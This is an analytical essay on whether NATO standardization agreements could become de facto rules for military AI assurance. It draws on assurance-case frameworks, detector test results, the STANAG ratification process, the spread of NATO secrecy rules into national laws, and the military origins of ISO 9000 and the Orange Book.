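# Whether military alliance standards will set the de facto rules for AI assurance

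## What AI assurance is and how an alliance makes a standard

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members' forces train and fight together, so they need common rules for ordinary things such as the size of a cartridge, the fuel connections at an airfield and the words in an order. NATO recognised this need in 1950, a year after its founding, and set up a Military Standardization Agency in 1951. Members have since concluded hundreds of standardization agreements, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022). Some alliance standards have also shaped civilian industry and national law.

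AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence to justify confidence that an AI system is safe, reliable, secure and lawful in its intended use. Armies have long needed to check their allies' equipment, and AI makes this harder. An army can measure a foreign cartridge, but it cannot tell by looking whether an ally's software will recognise a truck in fog, so it has to rely on such evidence.

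Nobody has yet settled who will write the rules for AI assurance. NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and promised a certification standard, while the European Union's AI Act exempts systems made only for defence. Alliance standards could therefore become de facto rules, which organizations follow because ignoring them would put them at a disadvantage, even though no law requires compliance. Whether this happens depends partly on what developers must do to meet assurance requirements and partly on how binding a NATO standard is.

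### Assurance step by step

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out an assurance procedure for the US defence department. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system used within its defined scope will serve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The three phases of the procedure are preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The main product is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim is true.

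Assurance cases are also used outside AI and the military. Regulators in several fields promote them to support certification, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review of such cases. In civil air traffic control, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to a computer model of British airspace. A description of the context limits the top-level "goal claim", and "property claims" about particular features make it specific.

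Suppose an army wants software to mark vehicles in infrared images from drones. The claim "the software finds vehicles" is too vague to test, so the army has to write down what the software is for (for example, alerting an analyst but not choosing targets), which cameras, flight heights and terrain it will be used with, and what misuse is foreseeable. The army can then claim that, within those limits, the software finds a stated share of vehicles with no more than a stated number of false alarms. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues sets neither number and prescribes no test method, so two armies could follow it fully and tolerate very different numbers of missed vehicles. An alliance that standardized this process would make its members' records consistent well before their results.

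The hazards come next. These are conditions that can lead to harm, such as unfamiliar terrain. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on Utah. The detectors scored between 53 and 63 out of 100 on a common accuracy measure. Detectors of the same four types trained using synthetic pictures of Utah scored between 69 and 75.

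Darkness is another hazard, at least for ordinary cameras. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested software that looks for missing people, and on 300 real night images from drones the software found 2 of 759 people. That figure does not apply to infrared vehicle detection, but software there might also fail by missing its targets. Such failures are hard to notice because an analyst can spot a box in the wrong place, but an image with no boxes looks the same whether the field is empty or the software missed everything in it.

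Some hazards go unexamined because no team's review covers them. Kapusta and colleagues describe a cyber team that checks a system for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanics, but neither examines how a deliberately altered image would affect the AI. A single assurance case is meant to reveal such gaps.

Test scores depend heavily on where the images come from. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained an infrared vehicle detector on three collections of drone images (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more exactly. The detector scored 63.3 on images held back from training in the same three collections, 50.8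 on a new collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a new collection that drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

Which of those numbers is the right one depends on the claim, so somebody has to judge the evidence. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, hold that justified confidence needs claims, evidence and an argument that joins them, and they worry most about the argument. Test evidence comes from one version of a system, under certain conditions, at chosen sample points and with chosen measures. It supports a claim about the system in the field only as far as each of these matches real use. The score of 63.3 is decent evidence about flights like those in the training images but nearly worthless as evidence about a drone at ten metres. The army can narrow its claim or improve the software.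 When the TNO team added real infrared images from the two new settings to the training data, the low scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3.

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the decision to field a system, which also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the test organization usually makes that decision. It might accept a score of 52.3 in wartime and reject the same score in peacetime, even if the evidence is read correctly both times. Its approval covers only the stated use.

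Kapusta and colleagues want users to monitor software in service for falling performance, changed conditions and incidents. They call for a new assessment at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever an unforeseen risk appears. The TNO experiments show why an update matters. The team tried several ways of making synthetic infrared images for training. Most helped, but one image generator sometimes moved the vehicles within the picture, so the labels no longer matched. The score of the detector trained on its output fell from 50.8 to 46.3 on the first new collection and from 25.6 to 21.1 on the second. On the familiar images, no synthetic method lowered the score by more than 0.4 points, so a developer who reran only the old test after that update would have seen almost no decline.

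A detector of this kind at least stays the same between updates. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory can change from week to week without anyone declaring it. They propose that evidence about such systems should carry an expiry condition and that a named owner should answer for the remaining uncertainty.

### Certificates, permissions and legal checks

Three official decisions can rest on this evidence, and people often confuse them. In certification, a recognized body formally states that a product, process or organization meets a standard. If it refuses, the maker of the vehicle detector may still sell to customers who don't require a certificate. In accreditation, the authority responsible for a network or a force decides whether a particular system may operate there. If it refuses, the detector cannot operate on that network, even if it is certified. Outside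 the military, "accreditation" often means the approval of a testing laboratory. Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or put into use. The law specifies whether the maker or an independent body carries out the check, and a product that fails cannot lawfully go on the market.

A legislature sets the consequences of failing a conformity assessment, and a network's owner sets those of being refused accreditation. Being refused a certificate has only the consequences that buyers, commanders or lawmakers choose to attach to it. NATO has no legislature, so the practical force of its standards needs separate study.

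### How a STANAG comes into force

A NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, records that member countries agree to implement a standard. The technical content is in a separate publication that the STANAG names. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out this procedure.

Any interested party may propose a standard, giving the subject, the need, a suggested solution and the urgency. NATO staff then ask the members whether the need is real and whether they can spare people for the work. Staff skip this step when the demand comes from the top, such as from a summit decision, because the members have already endorsed it. A senior NATO committee then approves a task, which names a working group and a lead drafter. The task also sets the promulgation criteria, which are the conditions the standard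 must meet before NATO issues it, including support from members.

The working group must first look for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, then for a civilian standards body willing to develop one jointly. It drafts a new standard only if all three searches fail. NATO (2025) used the first option in the fifth edition of STANAG 5524, which covers digital standards from outside the alliance. Armies might therefore receive an AI assurance standard that is issued by NATO but uses civilian text.

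The next step is ratification, a country's formal acceptance of the standard, which need not involve parliament. In Estonia, the armed forces (Kaitsevägi) handle it under an internal instruction, *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes*. They process NATO's requests much like other incoming official mail. A designated person registers a proposal, passes it on for analysis, checks the reply and sends it back.

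A country has six possible answers. It can ratify and implement on a schedule, or ratify and implement at an unspecified later date, and it can give either answer with or without reservations. It can also decline to ratify, or declare that it is not participating. A reservation lists the parts of the standard that the country does not intend to implement, or intends to implement only in part. All four kinds of ratification count towards the promulgation criteria. In principle, every ratifying country could enter a reservation on the one demanding clause, or give no implementation date, and the STANAG would still be promulgated. A refusal counts as an abstention unless the country also objects to promulgation, and one such objection halts the process.

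If the criteria are met and nobody objects, the NATO Standardization Office sends members a final request and waits ten working days, treating silence as consent. The office's director then signs a letter of promulgation, and the agreement takes effect that day or on a later date that lets all forces switch together.

Each country then implements the standard by putting it into its own orders, purchases and training. For equipment, that can mean writing the standard into national specifications and testing deliveries against it. Countries report their own progress through an electronic tool. NATO's committees monitor the reports and may take steps to "encourage" countries that are slow to implement a standard. The committees review each standard at least every five years, or within two years of issue if they used a fast-track procedure. Even two years is a long time for AI software, which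 its makers may retrain several times a year.

NATO describes allies' agreement to implement its standards as voluntary, which is fair in that each government chooses its own response, can attach reservations and may change its response later. Once a country has ratified an agreement, however, the directive's wording is that allies "shall" implement in line with their responses. *Standardization in NATO*, by the Czech defence standardization office, calls the system "basically voluntary" and adds that countries can agree to make particular standards mandatory.

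A standardization recommendation, or STANREC, is weaker than a STANAG. It lists useful practices for equipment but commits nobody to use them, and members approve it by not objecting instead of by ratifying it. NATO uses a STANAG when a standard serves interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces, equipment and software to work together, and a STANREC when the standard is only good practice. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI assurance, because allies can commit themselves to a common way of testing AI only if they regard it as something their forces need in order to operate together. If they see it as sound engineering that each country may do in its own way, they can only recommend it. NATO can convert one kind of document into the other, but only by going through ratification or approval again.

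### Four routes to practical force

Ratification alone would make an alliance standard a rather weak rule. The standard gains force when something a country or company wants depends on it, which can happen in four ways.

The most direct way for an alliance to get countries to follow a standard is to make it a condition of joining its forces or operations. NATO has said it needs its standards to certify units for the NATO Response Force, which was its rapid-reaction force at the time. Partner countries outside the alliance do not ratify NATO's standardization agreements (STANAGs), but NATO invites them to implement the standards, especially if they plan to contribute to its operations. A government that declines breaks no law and gives up no sovereignty, but its unit may not be able to take part.

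A defence ministry can make a standard a condition of purchase by writing it into a contract, so that companies must comply or lose the sale. The buying country needs no new statute because the contract is enforceable by itself. STANAG 4107, which concerns mutual quality assurance in defence buying, is an existing channel for this. ISC Defence Intelligence (2026) describes it as relying on a family of NATO quality requirements that follow the civilian standard ISO 9001.

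Under mutual recognition of test evidence, countries agree to accept one another's results, so a developer who tests in the agreed way only has to test once. This offers developers a saving, whereas the first two routes threaten them with a loss. Mutual recognition is harder for AI because results can change with the test conditions. A fuel sample that passes in one laboratory should pass in another, but the TNO detector lost more than half its score when the drones flew lower. An ally could trust the Dutch testers completely and still need to know whether the test images matched its own terrain, cameras and flight heights. Recognition would therefore have to cover the test conditions as well as the result.

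The last route is a shared product. When allies adopt the same software, they accept whatever testing its maker and first customers did, and the rules for connecting to it. NATO (2026) announced that its version of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command system, had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and a senior official spoke of sharing data under common standards. Shared software can shape assurance practice even if nobody ratifies a standard. A country that wants different tests must persuade the supplier, pay for the tests itself, or do without the product.

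### Three tests for a de facto rule

It is easy to call any influential document a de facto rule. Three tests make the label harder to earn:

1. Countries adopt the standard without a domestic legal duty to do so.
2. Refusal has a cost.
3. Developers test differently than domestic law alone would make them.

In the first test, adoption has to mean implementation. A country that ratifies a standard with a reservation on the hard clause, or with no date for implementing it, shows little more than goodwill. In the second test, declining the standard should lead to an identifiable loss, because a standard that countries can decline without consequence is only advice. The loss may fall on a government whose unit is left out of an operation, on a company that loses a contract, or on both if they have to pay for repeated tests.

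The third test is the hardest to pass, and it is the one that matters for AI safety. A STANAG could pass the first two while changing only the paperwork and not what engineers do. Suppose an alliance buyer requires results from low-altitude flights, no domestic law does, and the maker of the vehicle detector adds the test and discovers the drop to 25.6. The standard has then changed what people know about the system. The alliance's demand would have made no difference if the law had already required the test, or if the maker had planned it anyway out of prudence or fear of embarrassment. The evidence therefore has to show that testing changed because of the alliance's demand.

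## How NATO's secrecy rules changed national law, 1950 to 2026

NATO's rules for protecting secrets are the clearest case of an alliance requirement changing national legislation. Members adopted the first of these rules in a security agreement in January 1950, before NATO had a standardization agency, and the rules are separate from the STANAG system. Over the next half-century, they changed how Britain vetted its civil servants and which laws several Central and Eastern European parliaments passed before their countries joined NATO.

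NATO long refused to release the full policy. Alasdair Roberts, a public administration scholar then at Syracuse University, reconstructed it in 2002 from archives, national records and the few parts that governments had made public. He called his assessment "largely speculative", and some of the detail below comes from a 1964 edition.

### What the policy required

For most of NATO's history, its secrecy policy was set out in C-M(55)15(Final). This document contained the 1950 agreement and procedures for handling NATO's own classified papers. In 1955 members added minimum standards for how each country protected all sensitive information, whether or not it came from NATO. A defence ministry could have handled rules about NATO papers by itself, but rules about all of a government's secrets were likely to need legislation.

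Roberts identifies five features of the standards. The first, which he calls breadth, is that they covered every part of government, not just the armed forces or intelligence services. The reasoning was that members had a common interest in one another's secrets and needed to know that every country protected those secrets equally well.

Depth refers to how low the threshold was for information to fall under the rules. NATO's "confidential" grade covered information whose disclosure would be prejudicial to the alliance's interests. Information could be graded "restricted", one level lower, without meeting that test. Some later national laws set equally low thresholds. Czech law let officials restrict information if disclosure would be "unfavorable" to the republic, and Slovenian law let them do so if disclosure could harm an agency's work.

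Under centralization, each member had to maintain a national security organization that screened staff, gathered intelligence on espionage and subversion, and advised the government. This organization also needed the power to inspect how other departments protected NATO information. NATO's security office advised the national organizations and periodically inspected their systems, and members had to report possible breaches to that office.

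Controlled distribution combined two rules. The "need to know" rule let officials see a classified document only if their work required it, regardless of rank. Originator control gave the government that produced a document the final say over it. If Norway sent its allies a secret report, Denmark could not lower its classification or declassify it without Norway's consent. The rule was stricter for distribution outside NATO governments, where it covered even unclassified documents.

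The last feature was NATO's reliance on positive vetting, in which investigators actively look into a person's background before the person receives a clearance. The early policy required "unquestioned loyalty" and habits and associates that cast no doubt on a person's trustworthiness. Supervisors had to record any behaviour that might bear on security, and a reasonable doubt was enough for a person to lose clearance.

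NATO replaced the document with C-M(2002)49 on 17 June 2002, after a secret review. As far as Roberts could establish, the new version had separate parts for personnel, physical security, information and electronic systems. It too was closed to the public at the time.

### How the rules spread among the early members

American military planners led the drafting of the standards between 1953 and 1955, and sometimes overrode civilian officials in other governments who thought them excessive. Roberts links the strictness to politics in Washington, where Senator Joseph McCarthy was holding hearings on alleged communists in the army. In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration boasted that its new loyalty rules had already led to more than 2,000 dismissals.

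Britain had resisted American vetting methods for several years. Many of its policymakers found them distasteful and doubted that they worked. They preferred "negative vetting", a less comprehensive check, together with stricter criminal penalties for leaks. Because of this disagreement, early versions of NATO's policy did not include positive vetting.

The British government gave way on positive vetting in 1952. The defections of two of its diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, had weakened its case, and the United States had made clear that Britain would need such vetting to receive information about nuclear weapons. The process, which Britain conceded was "alien to our traditional practices", looked for character defects or "loose living" that might expose an official to blackmail.

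In this case the pressure came first from the United States, NATO's most powerful member. It would share information that Britain badly wanted only if Britain adopted an American domestic rule. NATO then put the same condition in its own text and applied it to all members.

Smaller members had less success in shaping the policy. As NATO prepared the 1955 document, Canada worried that the alliance's security bureau would gain an improper role in national policy, Denmark objected to rules on information unrelated to NATO, and Italy warned of constitutional difficulties. These objections did not change the policy's scope. In January 1955, Norway proposed abolishing the "restricted" grade, arguing that its vague definition might cause confusion. Most other members disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal "for the sake of unity". Denmark revived it in October 1957, arguing that the grading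 system encouraged officials to classify too much, but a majority rejected it.

### The collision with freedom of information

In 1966 the United States became the first NATO member to give its citizens a right to government documents. By 2001 all nineteen members except Germany, Luxembourg and Turkey had such laws. These laws presume that a citizen may see a document, whereas originator control under NATO's arrangements lets a foreign government decide.

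Britain settled the conflict in the alliance's favour by preserving originator control in section 27(3) of its Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, complained that the provision would let officials withhold harmless material, but the government opposed attempts to remove it. Scotland was drafting its own law at the time and had even less choice, because its agreement with the UK defence secretary required Scottish ministers to respect the terms of C-M(55)15(Final). That document, which the public could not read, therefore limited the public's right to information.

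Canada went further in its Anti-Terrorism Act of December 2001, which let the government remove a right of appeal against decisions to withhold information received from allies. The justice minister told parliament that allies would not share information without a guarantee of confidentiality. The British and Canadian governments wanted to protect the supply of information from other countries, and neither country risked losing its NATO membership over such a clause.

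The rules also reached countries outside NATO. In July 2000 the Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's member governments, agreed to comply with C-M(55)15(Final) as part of a cooperation agreement with NATO. The next month it excluded many classified documents from public access. In March 2001 it approved security regulations that replicated NATO's. The regulations obliged all fifteen EU countries, including four that did not belong to NATO (Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden), to take "appropriate national measures".

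### The enlargement round

In April 1999 NATO published its Membership Action Plan, which required candidate countries to have "sufficient safeguards and procedures" to protect the most sensitive information in line with NATO security policy. Candidates hurried to comply before the Prague summit in November 2002, where the alliance was due to decide on expansion.

By 15 November 2002, ten of the twelve countries Roberts examined had adopted laws giving the public a right to information, and eleven had adopted laws on state secrets.

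| Country | NATO status | Access-to-information law | State-secrets law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Candidate | 1999 | 1999 |
| Bulgaria | Candidate | 2000 | 2002 |
| Czech Republic | Joined 1999 | 1999 | 1998 |
| Estonia | Candidate | 2000 | 1999, amended 2001 |
| Hungary | Joined 1999 | 1992 | 1995, amended 1999 |
| Latvia | Candidate | 1998 | 1997 |
| Lithuania | Candidate | 2000 | 1995 |
| Macedonia | Candidate | None | Not available |
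| Poland | Joined 1999 | 2001 | 1999 |
| Romania | Candidate | 2001 | 2002 |
| Slovakia | Candidate | 2000 | 2001 |
| Slovenia | Candidate | None | 2001 |

Romania's secrecy law shows how the pressure worked. When the country's new right-to-information law came into force in December 2001, a secrecy bill was already under discussion. The Constitutional Court had struck down a first version on procedural grounds that April. On 3 April 2002, according to the Bucharest newspaper *Ziua*, a colonel from the Romanian Intelligence Service told the Senate's legal committee that "signals from Brussels" had arrived that morning, and that NATO might take a critical view of Romania if the bill did not pass before 16 April. "We agree with any form", he said, and asked the senators to pass it as soon as possible. They approved the text that the lower house had already passed.

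Several countries also tightened their vetting. Slovakia's new security agency planned to examine people's political and religious affiliations, as well as extramarital affairs that could be used for blackmail. In Poland, judges complained about intrusive investigations of their private lives, and the ombudsman questioned whether the clearance rules were constitutional.

### Requirement or pretext

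Roberts considers NATO's condition a simple explanation for the wave of secrecy laws, but the dates in his table only partly support it. Hungary and Lithuania passed their laws in 1995, Latvia in 1997 and the Czech Republic in 1998, so a condition published in April 1999 cannot have caused them. These governments may have been anticipating NATO's wishes, but the table doesn't show whether they were. Poland joined the alliance a month before the condition appeared. The explanation best fits Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, candidates that passed their laws in 2001 or 2002.

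Terrorism is another possible explanation for the secrecy laws of those years. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2012), a legal advocacy group, listed both the rise in terrorist attacks and NATO's 2002 policy as reasons why governments strengthened secrecy. It agreed with Roberts that the policy required members and applicants to tighten their systems. The timing favours the NATO explanation for at least two countries. Romania's court rejected the first version of the Romanian bill in April 2001, and Slovakia adopted its law in May, so both governments were working on secrecy laws months before the attacks of September 2001.

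It is harder to tell whether NATO required the specific contents of these laws. Observers at the time suspected that governments were using enlargement as an excuse for secrecy they wanted anyway, and *Ziua* ran its report under a headline about NATO as a "scarecrow". The colonel's words lend this some support. If any form of the bill would do, then NATO wanted a law to exist and left the drafting to the Romanian government. Domestic politics could also change a text, as in Slovakia, where protests from campaign groups forced the cabinet to withdraw a draft in February 2001. In Bulgaria, however, the foreign minister reportedly cited praise from NATO experts to defend a bill that critics found absurdly broad.

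In a comment for a Bulgarian website, Roberts pointed out that the United States had resisted broad penalties for leaks, especially for journalists and campaign groups that repeat sensitive information. A candidate country that wanted such penalties would therefore have had trouble arguing that NATO membership required them. The comparison is imperfect because NATO could ask more of an applicant than of its most powerful member.

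Legislators could not read the policy, so they had no good way to check a government's claim that NATO required a particular clause. When the EU Council's secretariat corresponded with NATO about the document in February 2002, NATO's security office replied that even unclassified NATO information was for official use only. NATO also told members to withhold their copies, and requests under several national freedom of information laws failed.

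Later comparisons of national laws also suggest that governments had room to choose. Transparency International's *Classified Information* (2016) found different rules in two NATO members. Polish law let officials keep certain sensitive data classified forever, while Lithuania could extend a document's secrecy by ten years as often as it liked. The paper judged Austria perhaps the furthest behind global trends, because secrecy was still the default there. Austria has never joined NATO, so a government can evidently adopt strict secrecy without being a member. But Austria was not free of NATO's influence, because the EU's regulations of 2001 had brought the alliance's handling rules there too.

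The evidence best supports the claim that NATO's condition explains why some candidates passed secrecy laws when they did, and probably why those laws shared certain features, such as a central security authority. It does not explain every broad definition or harsh penalty. As late as 2016, Transparency International found that little was known about NATO's information standards, so it is hard to be more exact about any one clause.

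### Why countries complied

The policy had force because candidates had to comply with it to join NATO, and members had to comply with it to receive other countries' secrets. Inspections and the duty to report breaches gave NATO some means of checking compliance afterwards. A member that ratifies a STANAG can enter a reservation on a clause it dislikes, but a candidate with two weeks to pass a bill could hardly negotiate.

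NATO's secrecy policy does well on the three tests for a de facto rule. Countries adopted it before domestic law required it, refusing had serious drawbacks, and officials had to change how they handled documents and vetted staff. Parliaments in many countries then wrote much of the policy into statute, turning a condition of cooperation into a legal obligation.

An alliance could enforce AI assurance in a similar way, for example by refusing to connect an ally's software without agreed test evidence. As the Romanian case suggests, a country under deadline might pass a law or publish a testing policy within weeks, before it has competent testers and suitable test data. NATO's inspectors would need to check the testing itself, which is harder than checking whether an office has a safe and its staff have clearances.

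NATO still applies the secrecy condition to countries outside the alliance. On 19 November 2026, it announced an arrangement with Moldova, a partner country, on a framework to protect the classified information they exchange (NATO, 2026).

### Secrecy rules and military AI in 2026

Rules that let allies trust one another with documents can also slow the sharing of data that AI systems need. A NATO official said the 32 members were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, and wanted policies for sharing AI-generated intelligence (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*).

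Originator control is one likely source of difficulty. It is easy to apply to a report that one government wrote, but software might combine a Polish drone image with a German radar track to estimate where an armoured brigade is heading. Poland and Germany could then each claim a say over who sees the estimate, and a third ally might need permission from both while the brigade is still moving.

The same rule can keep allies from seeing test evidence. If Dutch engineers tested a vehicle detector on classified infrared images, the Netherlands could control who read the results. Another army might learn only that the detector had passed, which is too little for mutual recognition.

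The problem will become more pressing if NATO builds larger shared systems. On 25 November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the NATO command responsible for modernising its forces, presented all 32 members with plans for a "combat cloud", a shared digital network for military operations. According to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026), he wants it to be operational in 2027 and plans to involve industry widely, drawing on lessons from Ukraine. Companies that handle classified data for the project will need clearances, and governments that supply the data will want to decide which allies and contractors may use it.

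## Military assurance standards that became civilian ones, 1959 to 2026

NATO's secrecy rules reached civilian life through parliaments, but two other defence requirements spread through contracts and certificates, without needing legislation. A method of auditing factories became the civilian quality standard ISO 9000, and a method of rating computer security became the Common Criteria. Both dealt with faults that a buyer cannot see by looking at the product, a problem AI assurance shares.

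### From inspecting goods to auditing factories

A defence ministry can check a shipment of boots by inspecting a few pairs, but a radar may pass every test on delivery and still contain a joint that will fail in its first winter. The Pentagon addressed such products in MIL-Q-9858, a 1959 specification that it revised in 1963 as MIL-Q-9858A. Beckerdite (1992) quotes the revised text's reasoning in a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards*. For complex equipment, inspection and testing alone could not ensure "effectively and economically" that goods matched the contract, so the supplier also had to control its manufacturing processes. A less demanding specification, MIL-I-45208, covered goods for which inspection was enough.

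MIL-Q-9858A required a radar maker to run a documented quality programme from design to installation. The maker needed written instructions for purchasing, machining, assembly and testing. It had to test raw materials, calibrate its gauges and let the government use them, and record the number of checks and the faults found. It also had to track the cost of scrap and repairs. If a part did not conform, the government decided whether to accept it. A government representative could disapprove the whole programme if its procedures were not working. MIL-Q-9858A was therefore a process standard, governing how the supplier worked and what it recorded, while the rest of the contract covered the radar's range and reliability.

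NATO adopted the American provisions in 1968 as AQAP-1, the first of its Allied Quality Assurance Publications, according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). The council, an American scientific advisory body, dates British defence adoption to 1970. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Standards in Defence News* (1987) gives 1973 as the year the ministry issued its own Defence Standards, identical to the AQAPs, for use in purchasing. The ministry is the more reliable source on its own contracts, and the earlier date may refer to a decision in principle.

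Military quality standards entered civilian use in 1979, when the British Standards Institution published BS 5750 for commercial use. By then many large customers had made their suppliers responsible for quality control and sent auditors to check on them. A supplier with twenty customers could face twenty audits, so firms wanted one certificate that everyone would accept, according to the University of Plymouth's *Quality Management Systems (ISO 9000)*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its ISO 9000 series on BS 5750 in 1987. Some phrases from MIL-Q-9858A appear almost word for word in the NATO and British texts and the first edition of ISO 9001, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

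The series offered three standards for certification. ISO 9001 covered design, production, installation and servicing, ISO 9002 left out design, and ISO 9003 covered only final inspection and testing. Ahmed (2000), in *Revisiting the ISO 9000 quality system on the eve of change*, estimated that ISO 9002 was the best fit for up to 70 per cent of organizations. Most certified firms may therefore have held a certificate that did not cover the design of their products.

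### How allies came to use one another's auditors

Auditing a factory in another country is expensive. STANAG 4107 lets one ally's officials do the audit for another ally. The current edition, the fourteenth, is NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025).

Suppose Norway buys radars from a German factory. Norway's quality authority may ask Germany for help only if it could not check the radars satisfactorily on arrival and has identified a risk in the product or the supplier. The contract must include the appropriate AQAP. Norway sends Germany a copy of the contract, names the AQAP and describes the risk. German officials then monitor the factory's work on that contract. They must alert Norway at once to any major deficiency that stops them from proceeding, and Norway can ask them to sign a statement of the work they have done.

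Germany normally charges nothing for this, which makes sense among countries that expect to need the same help in return. It also accepts no liability. If the radars are faulty, the factory is still responsible, although Germany must help Norway investigate.

Norway gets more from this arrangement than it would from a general certificate, because German auditors look for the risks that Norway has named. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a buyer that planned to fly its drones at ten metres could ask its ally to check how the developer had tested the software at that height.

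According to the UK Ministry of Defence, allies had been using the AQAPs in these exchanges for 15 years by 1987. Coverage is still incomplete. A NATO contact list from March 2025 shows no response on ratification from Albania or North Macedonia, and lists Montenegro's implementation as still to come. Only NATO members and agencies can take part in the mutual audits. Ukraine's defence ministry nevertheless made the 2025 text a national military standard from 7 October 2025. This brought paperwork but no right to free allied audits, so the ministry's motive was probably closer cooperation with NATO or easier defence trade.

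### What the civilian text left out

The US defence secretary's office compared ISO 9001 with MIL-Q-9858A section by section and made 38 comments, which Beckerdite reproduces. Unlike MIL-Q-9858A, ISO 9001 required managers to define and document their commitment to quality, train everyone whose work affected it, and audit their own system. It also had a whole section on controlling design. Only MIL-Q-9858A required laboratory tests of raw materials where necessary, data on the cost of poor quality, and government access to the supplier's measuring equipment. It also provided for government inspection at subcontractors' plants.

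Beckerdite made his own comparison before he found the Pentagon's, and he saw no significant difference in what ISO 9001 and MIL-Q-9858A covered. A panel at a meeting of industry and government quality staff also judged them generally equivalent. It thought ISO 9001 was stronger on design, training and management commitment, and MIL-Q-9858A was stronger on calibration, faulty supplies and government review. These judgments depend partly on how one reads the standards. Beckerdite and the Pentagon matched up the paragraphs of the two documents so differently that he took it as proof of how subjective both texts were.

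In his view, the sections with no counterpart in ISO 9001 mostly gave the government legal rights of access and did not define a quality programme. That fairly describes the clause on visiting subcontractors. He also saw the American emphasis on testing incoming material as an outdated reliance on inspection. This is less convincing, because a laboratory test can find a bad batch of steel even when the supplier's paperwork is in order. The civilian standard kept the military method of auditing a firm's procedures, but it dropped some of the buyer's rights of access and an explicit demand for physical tests.

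### Which standard American contractors followed

AQAP-1 came from the American specification MIL-Q-9858, which was nine years older, so some accounts are wrong to say that the United States introduced MIL-Q-9858 in place of the AQAPs. They are largely right that it never imposed the AQAPs on its own contractors. In 1992 Beckerdite still described MIL-Q-9858A and MIL-I-45208A as the primary quality standards in Pentagon contracts.

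The United States has ratified STANAG 4107 with reservations. The Pentagon's purchasing regulations (DFARS 246.406, *Foreign governments*) require American departments to follow the agreement when they ask a NATO ally for quality assurance or perform it for one. An American factory that makes radars for Norway may therefore work to an AQAP, while one that supplies only the US Army need not.

NATO began to revise AQAP-1 in the mid-1970s, partly to harmonize European and American requirements, but finished the text only in 1981 and brought it into effect in May 1984. The Pentagon followed NATO in August 1989, when an assistant secretary of defense decided to adopt the three ISO standards in full, with military supplements, and described this as "an approach similar to that taken by NATO".

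NATO's own quality standards are now based on the civilian one, ISO 9001. The current edition of AQAP-2110, NATO's quality standard for design, development and production, includes the applicable requirements of ISO 9001:2015 (NATO, 2016; Scrimshire, *Doing business with the MoD and NATO countries*). NATO also gives buyers a questionnaire to help them choose an AQAP, with questions such as whether the supplier will develop software and whether updates will change the product during its lifetime. If the answer to any question is "yes", "maybe" or "unknown", the buyer must put AQAP requirements in the contract or obtain a concession.

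### Whether certified firms made better products

The works that recommend ISO certification offer little evidence that it improves products. Ahmed promises fewer errors, less waste and higher profits but gives no measurements. The National Research Council says continuing improvement follows once a firm documents its processes and keeps its records, although the industry and government panel had found ISO 9001 weak on continuing improvement.

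Beckerdite interviewed quality managers at 25 American companies that were already ISO-certified, and all of them supported the use of ISO 9000 in Pentagon contracts. He acknowledged that choosing only certified companies biased the answers. The interviews also cannot show whether certification reduced defects, because they included no uncertified companies. The companies paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient, though Beckerdite thought that professional reputation kept them rigorous.

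Defence ministries had developed the method, but the managers he interviewed sought certification mainly to satisfy commercial customers. Only eight of the 25 knew that the Pentagon was considering ISO 9000, and only one said its policy had influenced the company's decision, as a minor factor. They wanted to sell in Europe, where they expected customers to require the certificate once the single market opened after 1992. One company had sought it for a European customer who was buying a marine engine. At the time, 225 American firms held registration. By 2000, according to Ahmed, more than 100 countries had adopted the series.

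Several managers complained that the standard listed what a firm had to do but gave little guidance on how to do it, and one compared it to a blank sheet of paper. This lack of detail let the same text serve an engine maker and an electronics firm, but it also made a certificate depend heavily on the procedures a firm chose to write down. Software teams found the standard hardest to apply because much of their work did not follow a fixed process.

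### The Orange Book and its ratings

By the late 1960s, many users could share one mainframe computer, and the American armed forces wanted to keep secrets on machines that people without security clearances also used. The air force's transport command, for instance, ran mostly unclassified cargo flights but occasionally had a secret mission. A Pentagon task force concluded that no existing technology could safely keep the secrets from uncleared users. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* recounts that the Pentagon first paid for secure systems of its own, then decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria and rate commercial products against them instead.

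The US Department of Defense set up an evaluation centre within the National Security Agency in 1981. It published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983, with a final edition in 1985. The ratings ran from D, for products that earned nothing higher, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.
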